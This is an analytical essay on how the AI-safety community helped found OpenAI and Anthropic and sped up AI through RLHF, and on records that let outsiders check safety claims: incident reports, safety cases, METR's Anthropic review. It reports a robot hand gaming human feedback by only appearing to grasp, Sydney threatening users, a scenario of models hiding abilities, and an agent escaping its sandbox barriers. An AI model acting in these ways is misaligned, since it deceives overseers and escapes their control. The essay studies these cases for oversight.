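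The email became public years later through a lawsuit, so Altman presumably didn't write it to impress anybody. It is close to conclusive evidence that fear of AI, and of Google's lead in it, helped to create OpenAI. In 2023 Altman also wrote that Yudkowsky had been critical in the decision to start the company. He may have been teasing a critic, but Hagey also traces OpenAI partly to the relationships between Yudkowsky, Thiel and Altman. Although the founders accepted the community's warning, they talked about spreading AI widely, which many people in the community thought dangerous.

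In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years, far more than it had given to other groups working on AI risk (Open Philanthropy 2017). OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy offered general support, even though it described most of OpenAI's work as advancing the state of the art. In return, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee safety and governance. In its published explanation, Open Philanthropy justified the grant more by this partnership than by what the money would fund.

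Open Philanthropy's grant made up more than a fifth of the donations OpenAI received as a nonprofit, which OpenAI later put at about $135 million. But Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 mattered far more to the large models that followed.

Open Philanthropy relied heavily on its technical advisers when it identified OpenAI as one of the two most important AI companies. Two of these advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI. They also shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this. It also said in advance that it would judge the grant by whether the partnership had led to concrete differences in what OpenAI did.

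The board's biggest attempt to use its power suggests this influence was weak. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board in 2021, the year Karnofsky left it. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman was back within five days, and Toner left the board.

The community contributed most to Anthropic. Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded the company in 2021. Tallinn led its first funding round, of $124 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, also invested. Sam Bankman-Fried, a celebrated effective altruist at the time who was later convicted of fraud, led the second round, of $580 million, in April 2022.

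Other investors might have funded Anthropic if the community hadn't. Cohere, a Canadian company whose founders included one of the inventors of the transformer (the design behind modern language models), had raised about $165 million from ordinary venture capitalists by February 2022. But Anthropic got more than four times as much, and without the community it would probably have started smaller and stayed behind for longer. After 2023 Google and Amazon invested billions, and the early backers' money became a small part of the total.

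Gregory writes in *How Fear Fueled the Race to Build Artificial Intelligence* that the people most worried about AI safety became the ones who accelerated towards AGI. That is a fair description of OpenAI's and Anthropic's founders, but less so of the many researchers and campaigners who never worked for either company.

### Learning from human feedback

Safety researchers also developed a technique that made AI much easier to sell. A language model first learns to predict the next word of a text, which doesn't make it helpful. If someone asks it a question, it may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains it to give answers that people like:

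1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to the same request, and people say which they prefer.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these preferences and gives each answer a score.
4. Engineers use reinforcement learning to adjust the first model so that its answers score higher.

The reward model turns comparisons into scores with a simple formula. If it gives answer A a score of a and answer B a score of b, then the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

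1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

If two answers score 2 and 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 73%. During training, engineers adjust the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the choices people made. The reward model can then score answers that nobody has read, so people need to read only a small share of them. In the last step, engineers usually also penalise the language model for drifting too far from where it started, because it might otherwise produce strange text that scores well but reads badly.

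Christiano, Amodei and colleagues published an early version of the method in 2017. They taught a simulated figure to do a backflip by having a person pick the better clip from about 900 pairs of short videos, which took less than an hour. Nobody had to define a backflip in code, which mattered to safety researchers because nobody knows how to define human values in code. The method also had an obvious weakness. When the researchers tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, the hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it.

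Christiano expected problems like this. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people judge its actions, and that this would eventually fail because some actions are too hard to judge. He wanted to work on remedies, such as having AI systems help people judge, or having the systems argue against each other in front of a human referee. But before 2017 most researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so he set out to show that it worked.

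The method worked very well. In early 2022 OpenAI reported that its raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with all four steps to answers from GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI used the same method for ChatGPT, which it released that November. Analysts estimated that 100 million people were using ChatGPT each month by January 2023. Google and Microsoft were soon competing to catch up.

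### What did it cost?

In a 2023 assessment of his own work, Christiano argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have put the basic solutions into practice, and that more ambitious methods share many parts with those solutions. He also thought that people learn things from building real systems that they don't learn from arguing about imaginary ones.

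He weighed this against the complaint that RLHF had sped up AI by making it profitable. He answered that imitating good examples, the first of the four steps, works nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once they needed it. He guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including some on early language models, had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent over those four years, which would have brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He called both figures wild guesses, and he was judging his own work.

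He also answered the worry that RLHF hides a model's faults by teaching it to look good. He said that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that companies that couldn't use it would patch the same faults in cruder ways. He seems right about companies, but the robot hand shows why people worry, since the person watching the video couldn't tell that anything was wrong.

One critic, replying to Christiano, thought he had badly underestimated the harm. The critic estimated that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI as an extra $10 billion of investment, and credited at least half of that to RLHF. The critic also argued that RLHF was not bound to spread, because between GPT-3 and ChatGPT the only lab besides OpenAI to set up such training was Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI.

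DeepMind was also training a chatbot with human feedback. It described the chatbot, Sparrow, in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. But Geoffrey Irving, one of the senior researchers on Sparrow, had led OpenAI's first work on RLHF for language models before moving to DeepMind. So before ChatGPT, the best-known chatbots trained this way came from people who had worked together at OpenAI. That supports the critic's case that the community made the danger worse. University researchers had experimented with human feedback before 2017, which suggests that someone would eventually have developed the method anyway, though it doesn't show how soon.

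Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was free and easy to use, and because it let the public see progress that had been building up since GPT-3. He expected that a model trained only on good example conversations would have had much the same effect.

A few weeks later, in February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot for its Bing search engine, known as Sydney, which insulted and threatened some of its users. One outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it on examples without RLHF. The critic concluded that a chatbot without RLHF wasn't fit to sell. Another participant replied that Microsoft had just done the training badly, since Sydney repeated itself in a way that older models without RLHF did not. Sydney suggests that imitation was harder to get right than Christiano had implied, though one chatbot with an uncertain history can't settle the question.

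The two sides were closer than they first appeared. The critic had been counting all investment in AI, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of only 2% to 5%. Christiano accepted that, and estimated that AGI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. The critic estimated eight to 16 weeks. If half of the critic's estimate is attributed to RLHF, its share is four to eight weeks, much more than a few days but much less than a year.

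### Ten thousand chips

Christiano thought the better argument for harm concerned the safety-minded people who trained large language models. Amodei, the main example, helped build GPT-2 because he wanted a model that could hold a meaningful conversation about human values, so that people could give it feedback. For its successor, GPT-3, he wanted to use all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, at a time when a few dozen chips counted as a large training run. Some colleagues argued for scaling up more gradually. Amodei planned to scale up as fast as possible but hold back the release, to give OpenAI time to make the model safe before others caught up.

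The plan failed within weeks. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020 and began offering it to outside developers in June. That January, four of Anthropic's future founders had also helped write a paper showing how reliably language models improve with more data, computing power and parameters, so every competitor could see what to do next.

Critics argue that nobody else was about to do what OpenAI did. Google had invented the transformer, but its leaders rejected a proposal to pool the company's computing power for one giant model, and changed their minds only after ChatGPT alarmed them. Meta's leaders also declined to invest heavily. This is the best evidence that OpenAI made a large difference, but the critics overstate it, because Google was slower to sell such models than to build them. In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, Google described a language model three times the size of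 GPT-3.

The sizes of earlier models allow a rough estimate of GPT-3's lead. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019, and a Microsoft model had 17 billion a year later. If the largest models had kept growing at that rate, one would have matched GPT-3's 175 billion after

ln(175/17) / ln(17/1.5) = 0.96 years,

or around January 2021. GPT-3 appeared about eight months before that. Two points make a poor trend, and the first was OpenAI's own work, so eight months may be too low. It may also be too high, since a lead in size doesn't bring AGI forward by the same amount.

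Anthropic showed some restraint at first. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for research, though it could have launched a chatbot months before ChatGPT. But by April 2023 it had released Claude, and a leaked pitch to investors described plans to spend $1 billion on a model ten times as capable as the strongest at the time.

### Later, faster and less careful?

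The community's defenders reply that somebody would have built these companies, or similar ones, anyway. Computer chips were getting cheaper, and researchers in many places were training larger models. That is a good reason to think AI would have reached its present state eventually, but not necessarily as soon, and the charge is that the community sped it up.

Some defenders even argue that delay would have been dangerous. If AI developers had waited while chips kept improving, they could have scaled up much faster once they started, leaving less time to react. This is called a hardware overhang. Christiano thinks the effect was real, and guesses that it outweighs all the extra direct safety work that slower progress would have allowed. Critics reply that buying chips encourages manufacturers to make more of them, so early scaling also made later scaling faster.

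The policy researcher David Manheim has imagined a history in which Yudkowsky never met the people who mattered and nobody took AGI seriously. In this history, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't exist. Language models arrive years later, inside cloud-computing companies, as dull but profitable office software. Few companies bother with human feedback because it is expensive, and they leave customers to deal with offensive or false answers. When an AI system falsely tells a telecoms company's customers that engineers have already visited, or writes hospital discharge plans so badly that patients die, the companies patch the fault and carry on.

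In Manheim's scenario, somebody then notices that scaling works. By 2027 the companies are spending billions of dollars on models, with much better chips than anyone had in 2024, and are using the models internally without telling the public. The models hide some of their abilities, but nobody is checking for that. This world reaches roughly the same point as ours, but progress is faster at the end and hardly anyone is working on safety.

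Manheim says the story isn't evidence. He wrote it to challenge people who assume that without the community, AI would have come later and developers would have been just as careful. The challenge is fair, because those critics are also imagining a history. But he chose the details of his. For example, the only maker of the most advanced chip-making machines licenses its technology to its customers, which removes a bottleneck that might have slowed the final rush. Another writer could keep the bottleneck and give governments ten years to prepare.

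The differences between AI companies described earlier are some evidence for the part about carelessness, since Anthropic, which has the closest ties to the community, is usually near the top. Companies with no such ties would probably have done less, though they might have caught up after their first scandal, as Microsoft did when it reined in Sydney.

A related reply is that the community's harms and benefits should be judged by the same standard. If the founding of three companies counts against the community because its ideas inspired them, then the safety field that grew up alongside them should count in its favour, including the safer behaviour of some models and the new company policies. Critics can't trace harm through a long chain of influence and then demand direct proof of every benefit, and defenders can't say that OpenAI would have existed anyway while taking full credit for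 its safety team. Using the same standard doesn't show that the harms and benefits are equal, so both still have to be estimated.

### The sum

To judge the net effect on the probability of a catastrophe, we need three numbers: how many months earlier dangerous AI will arrive because of the community, how much each lost month adds to the risk, and how much risk the community's other work removes. The net benefit is then

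risk removed − (months of acceleration × added risk per month).

People have only guessed at the first number, and their guesses are far apart.

| What is being counted | Who made the guess | How much sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | Christiano | A few days |
| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1 to 4 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | The critic who replied to him | 8 to 16 weeks |
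| Everyone at OpenAI with effective altruist motives | A participant in a 2023 online discussion | 6 months to 3 years |
| OpenAI's existence (time to a product like ChatGPT) | The 2025 critic of Anthropic | At least a few years |

Much of the spread comes from counting different things. The last row is also about a product, and a chatbot that arrives three years early doesn't necessarily bring AGI forward by three years.

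The value of a month is even harder to estimate, and it depends on which month the community lost. By the rough staff count given earlier, a month of the field's work amounted to about 33 person-years in 2022 and 92 in 2025. If the field would have grown on the same dates whatever AI did, speeding up AI removes a month at the end, when the field is largest. If the field grows because AI impresses people, as it did after ChatGPT, its growth also happens earlier, and the lost month is one from the early years, when little work was being done. Christiano leans towards the second view, pointing out that people did little work to reduce AI risk in an average week of 2018.

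All the numbers in the next table are invented, to show how small changes in them can change the answer. Changes in risk are in percentage points, so 1.5 means the probability of a catastrophe falls by 1.5 points, for example from 10% to 8.5%.

| Case | Months of acceleration | Added risk per month | Risk removed | Net effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | 12 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.3 lower |
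| More acceleration | 18 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.3 higher |
| Each month matters more | 12 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 0.3 higher |
| Safety work achieves less | 12 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.2 higher |
| 18 months of acceleration, half of which a hardware overhang would have cancelled | 9 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.6 lower |

If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, 0.3 percentage points of risk equals 24 million deaths in expectation. With these numbers, the community has saved tens of millions of lives in expectation if it sped AI up by 12 months, but lost tens of millions if it sped AI up by 18. The break-even point is 15 months, well within one person's estimate that OpenAI's staff alone sped AI up by six months to three years.

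That person nevertheless thought Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was probably the best it had ever made, because of the influence that came with it. In the same discussion, he said that accepting 0.001% faster AI progress to make OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment would be an amazingly good trade, though he thought the true speed-up was much larger. Another participant guessed that a 0.1% speed-up would do more harm than the added focus would do good, but said a decent argument could change his mind. They disagreed about the value of a month's delay in AI progress, and neither had any way to measure it.

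The evidence that the community sped up AI is stronger than the evidence about whether it did net harm. Letters, funding records and published papers show that its members helped create OpenAI and Anthropic and helped make language models useful. There is no comparable evidence of how much risk is added when AI arrives a month sooner, or how much the safety work has removed. People who are confident either way are mostly relying on what they already believed about those two amounts.

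Someone deciding whether to join the field now has less reason to worry about speeding up AI, because companies already spend so much on it that one more researcher concerned about risk will make little difference. In 2015, a few such people could help start a company. But some people in the community think this argument understates the risk. They argue that those who take superintelligence seriously are unusually good at working out what to build next, and point to Anthropic, which started far behind OpenAI and DeepMind and caught up.

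## What records would let an outsider check a claim of success?

Arguments about whether the community's effect has been good or bad often depend on facts that only AI companies hold, such as what a company was about to release, how often its models misbehave and how fast its research is going. An outsider can check a claim of success only if someone recorded these facts at the time and lets other people read them. Some such records exist, though few were meant for this purpose.

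### Counting incidents

Since 2020 the AI Incident Database has collected cases, mostly from news stories, in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Stanford's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023.

The 56% rise in incidents could mean that AI became more harmful per use, that people used it more, or that journalists paid more attention. ChatGPT went from about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to about 300 million in December 2024. If all use of AI had tripled like that, incidents per user would have fallen by almost half. But the database also covers deepfakes, driverless cars and facial recognition, for which the number of ChatGPT users is the wrong denominator.

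The count depends on three quantities:

reports = amount of use × failures per use × share of failures reported.

Knowing the amount of use isn't enough, because the share reported can change too. These figures for a company's AI agents are invented:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of agent work | 10 million | 60 million |
| Reported failures | 100 | 300 |
| Reported failures per million hours | 10 | 5 |
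| Share of failures reported | 50% | 25% |
| Actual failures | 200 | 1,200 |
| Actual failures per million hours | 20 | 20 |

Failures had risen sixfold and the failure rate had not changed, but the company could announce that the rate had halved, and a critic could reply that failures had tripled.

For agents, hours of work are probably the best denominator for a failure rate, provided that companies separately report the hours in which agents could reach the internet or change other people's files. To estimate what share of failures gets reported, someone has to find failures independently and check how many are already on record, which is how astronomers check their catalogue of asteroids. An auditor could do this by rereading a random sample of an AI company's logs. Two outsiders did something similar without the logs when they found OpenAI's agents on a German wiki, and what they found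 was missing from the public record.

California's SB 53 now requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and to alert an authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Of the four kinds of incident the law defines, two require a death or an injury, and one requires harm from a catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Few near misses will meet these definitions. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, injured nobody, so it would count only under the fourth, if at all.

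The European Union's rules cover more incidents than California's law. The EU code of practice gives the makers of the most powerful models two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and up to 15 days for other serious harm. But neither set of rules requires officials to publish individual reports or companies to state how much people used the model. California's office will publish only an anonymised summary each year.

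Many of the worst incidents of 2026 also happened inside companies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets both laws. OpenAI applies the framework's risk assessments to models it has deployed externally, but to internal models only "in some cases", where the danger is that a model gets around oversight. A research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

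Incident reports can be useful even when they can't be used to calculate a rate. Since 1976, American pilots have reported their own mistakes to NASA in return for confidentiality and some protection from penalties. Investigators use the reports to find hazards, but NASA warns readers not to treat the number of reports as a measure of how common a problem is. An AI reporting system that worked equally well would help engineers prevent accidents, but advocates could not use its yearly total to show that accidents had become rarer.

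### An argument that somebody can attack

Unlike a count of incidents, which covers only past events, a safety case sets out in advance why a company thinks a system will be safe enough, so other people can look for mistakes in the reasoning. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI companies did, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues for extending them to the most capable models, on the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

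A simple safety case for a training run might look like this:

1. **Claim.** During training, the model will not act on any computer outside the training system.
2. **Argument.** Three barriers would all have to fail. A filter blocks the internet, a monitor stops the run if the filter leaks, and staff can stop it by hand within 30 minutes.
3. **Evidence.** Testers tried to get through the filter, planted violations for the monitor to catch, and timed the staff in drills.
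4. **Doubts.** The authors list every way they could be wrong and what they did about each. Perhaps somebody left a connection open for logging, or one software fault could disable both the filter and the monitor.

The estimated risk can depend heavily on whether safeguards fail independently. Suppose the filter fails in one run out of 100, the monitor misses one leak in 20, and staff respond too slowly one time in 10. If these failures are independent, the model escapes in one run out of 20,000. If every fault that breaks the filter also breaks the monitor, it escapes in one run out of 1,000.

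All three kinds of barrier failed when OpenAI's agent reached an outside chatbot on 20 September 2026. OpenAI had written its assumption about internet access into its safety case, so it could later say exactly which part of its reasoning was false. An outsider who had read the document in August could have asked how anybody knew the assumption was true. In September, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce safety cases for frontier training. How much that would help outsiders depends on who reads the cases, whether the reader can refuse permission, and how much the public sees.

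Engineers in other industries have long complained that safety cases invite confirmation bias. One of them, Nancy Leveson, argues that people who have to prove a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She would rather they tried to show that it is unsafe.

The worst example is the safety case that BAE Systems prepared for the Royal Air Force's fleet of Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft. Not long afterwards, in September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open without making this clear to its customer. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found the danger.

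AI companies could reduce the bias by paying a separate team to write the doubts and publishing how many of them the authors failed to answer. A record of how often a safety case has led a company not to go ahead would also help. If a company has written 20 safety cases and judged the system safe in every one, an outsider can learn very little from the twenty-first.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

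Outsiders can also send someone to investigate inside a company. METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most ambitious attempt so far, but other outsiders can check very little of its finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces the list of what they saw, which includes test scores for unreleased models, computing power used in training, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a few things it thought too sensitive and put some topics off limits in the interviews.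 Two Anthropic researchers collected data, did analysis and commented on the work throughout, so METR depended on the people it was assessing to explain the evidence.

METR and Anthropic had agreed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing parts. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. The public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". It also has a summary in place of the detailed description of the data.

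Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show rivals how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. This is a serious reason, but readers can't tell whether it is the real one, because a company would give the same reason if the evidence were merely embarrassing.

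The remaining evidence is mostly one benchmark index, and it is less certain than "twice as fast" suggests. METR's best estimate from the index was 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the index may also exaggerate because it covers tasks that are easy to mark. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated these guesses as very weak evidence.

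METR's access was most useful for comparing what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In August Anthropic published a risk report stating that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. It concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

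The difference mattered because Anthropic's policy contains an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, a conclusion no outsider could have reached from the public report.

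### Who checks the evaluators?

Readers who can't see the evidence have to trust the evaluator, so METR's independence is now publicly disputed. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be disqualified for a conflict of interest.

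The next complaint is about METR's funding. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access and free use of their models. It announced in August that it had raised $71 million in six months, and Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) lists several large foundations and groups tied to effective altruism among its funders. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* relays a claim by the writer Kevin Bass that some of METR's support can be traced to Dustin Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic. Moskovitz says a foundation holds all his Anthropic shares and that he gains nothing personally. Protos did not verify Bass's claim, but even if it is false, a donor whose foundation owns part of a company has some interest in how evaluators describe that company.

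METR belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that has written a standard for independence. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a revolving door between such groups, their funders and the AI industry. Its sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), argues that the standard doesn't cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers, and lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard also can't remove evaluators' fear of losing future access if they write a harsh report.

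Mother Jones reports that Anthropic offered a job to one of the METR report's co-authors during the project. The co-author declined, and METR disclosed the offer and changed its policy so that anyone who receives such an offer must now step aside. METR also said that none of its employees held Anthropic shares at the time.

METR's publications are better evidence of whether it is independent than its friendships are. A captured evaluator should avoid conclusions that embarrass the company. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR criticised a staff survey for having too few people and badly framed questions. The finding about the August threshold was also awkward for Anthropic. The headline figure from November is weaker evidence of independence, because Anthropic was about to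 sell shares to the public and investors may like to hear that a company's research has doubled in speed.

So the charge that METR writes flattering reviews looks wrong, but Gyges's point about authority is much harder to answer. None of these criticisms forced Anthropic to stop anything, and nobody knows what METR would do, or what Anthropic would let it publish, if it found a reason to cancel a valuable launch. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces "employee-like access" for METR and says that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. But an evaluator that needs access depends on the company that grants it, unlike the bank examiners Anthropic offers as a model, who don't need the bank's permission.

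Some arrangements are better than the one in November. For its May report on four companies, METR let the companies approve which non-public evidence it disclosed but gave them no editorial control. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, it saw both the full and redacted drafts and commented on the redactions. A second evaluator with different funders could read the full 100 pages and state publicly whether the conclusions follow. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see those pages, by subpoena if necessary.

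An evaluation also covers only what the evaluators had time to test. METR and Redwood Research, for example, had not verified the fixes OpenAI reported after its own incidents.

### Grades for companies, reviews of grants

Anyone can read the AI Safety Index, in which the Future of Life Institute publishes letter grades for AI companies. The institute's staff collect evidence from public documents and from a questionnaire they send to the companies. Outside experts then grade each company in six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade of the eight companies, a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of superhuman AI.

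The index is most useful for comparing companies. It shows which ones publish a safety plan or let outsiders test a model before release, so an evaluator could use it to start looking for a comparison group. But the graders mostly see what companies disclose, so a company can raise its grade by writing more. They also grade practices whose effect on harm nobody has measured. OpenAI's grade rose from C to C+ between July and December 2025, but the index added indicators and graders during that time, so the rise may not mean that OpenAI changed.

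The index isn't neutral either. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, and its graders have included Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, which sponsored SB 53. This is less of a problem because the index includes its evidence, so a sceptic can regrade the companies. Readers of METR's November report have no similar way to check it.

Funders also have records of what each organisation promised when it asked for money. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has published some evaluation of its own field-building. In 2020 it surveyed more than 200 people who it thought were doing, or were likely to do, valuable work on the long-term future, and asked what had led them to it. The answers helped it compare programmes, fellowships and books. But it surveyed only people who had already joined the field, so it didn't hear from those whom the same programmes had bored or put off. People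 are also poor judges of what they would have done otherwise. Even perfect answers would show only that a programme produced researchers.

Grant-by-grant reviews come closer to letting an outsider check a claim of success. In 2021 the researcher Nuño Sempere looked up what had become of projects that the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller funder, had supported two or three years earlier, and rated them against what he would have expected. He worked mainly from public information and couldn't tell what the recipients would have done without the money. But he started from a complete list of grants, including failures, which few published accounts of the field's achievements do.

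A funder could do better by publishing its forecast with each grant. Open Philanthropy took a step towards this when it promised to judge its OpenAI grant by concrete differences in the company's conduct. For outsiders to check the result, it would also have had to say which differences it would look for, by what date, and how likely it thought each was without the grant.

### "This evaluation prevented a harmful release"

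These records are most useful together. In the waterworks example, an eight-week delay followed the evaluator's report. Suppose the evaluator claims that its test prevented a harmful release. Everything in the table is invented.

| What to record | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Decision as planned beforehand | "They were about to launch" | Minutes of 3 March approve a launch on 24 March with no further repairs |
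| Finding | "We found serious risks" | On 10 March the evaluator reports that 14 of 20 novices with the model completed a mock attack, against 3 of 20 without it |
| Changed decision | The launch came eight weeks late | Minutes of 12 March postpone the launch and give the finding as the reason; with the repaired model, 4 of 20 novices succeed |
| Rival explanations | Not discussed | Computing power was ready, and the company's own testers had passed the model |
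| Developers that did not run the test | Not discussed | Three rivals launched similar models that spring; the evaluator tests them later, and two give novices the same help |

The weak version isn't worthless. Suppose 40% of launches slip by a month or more for ordinary reasons, and that a company which took the finding seriously would certainly postpone. Somebody who began with a 50% belief that the report caused the delay should then move to

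1 / (1 + 0.4) = 0.71,

or 71%. Now add the minutes. If minutes like these would exist in 60% of cases in which the report caused the delay, but in only 3% of cases in which it didn't, they favour the claim by 20 to one and raise the belief to 98%. The 3% allows for a company that had already decided to wait and found the evaluator's report a respectable excuse.

Chance alone would produce a gap as large as 14 to 3 only about once in 1,900 such trials, so the evaluator can say with some confidence that it kept a dangerous ability out of one product. Judging whether the release would have been harmful requires the information in the last row of the table, which evaluators have the least reason to fill in.

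The two rivals with the same flaw let us see what happens when such a model goes on sale. If investigators trace several attempted attacks on waterworks to the rivals' models, the danger was real. If a year passes with no attempts, and somebody was looking for them, the danger was probably smaller than the evaluator thought. But the rivals also weaken the claim, because attackers can switch to their models. If half the people whom the repaired model refuses would do so, the repair prevents only half the attacks that it appears to.

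One completed table can still mislead, because the evaluator chose which case to show. An evaluator that has tested 40 models before launch should expect about 16 of the launches to be delayed for ordinary reasons, even if no company read its reports. It should fill in the table for all 40 models, including those that launched on schedule with the flaw unfixed.
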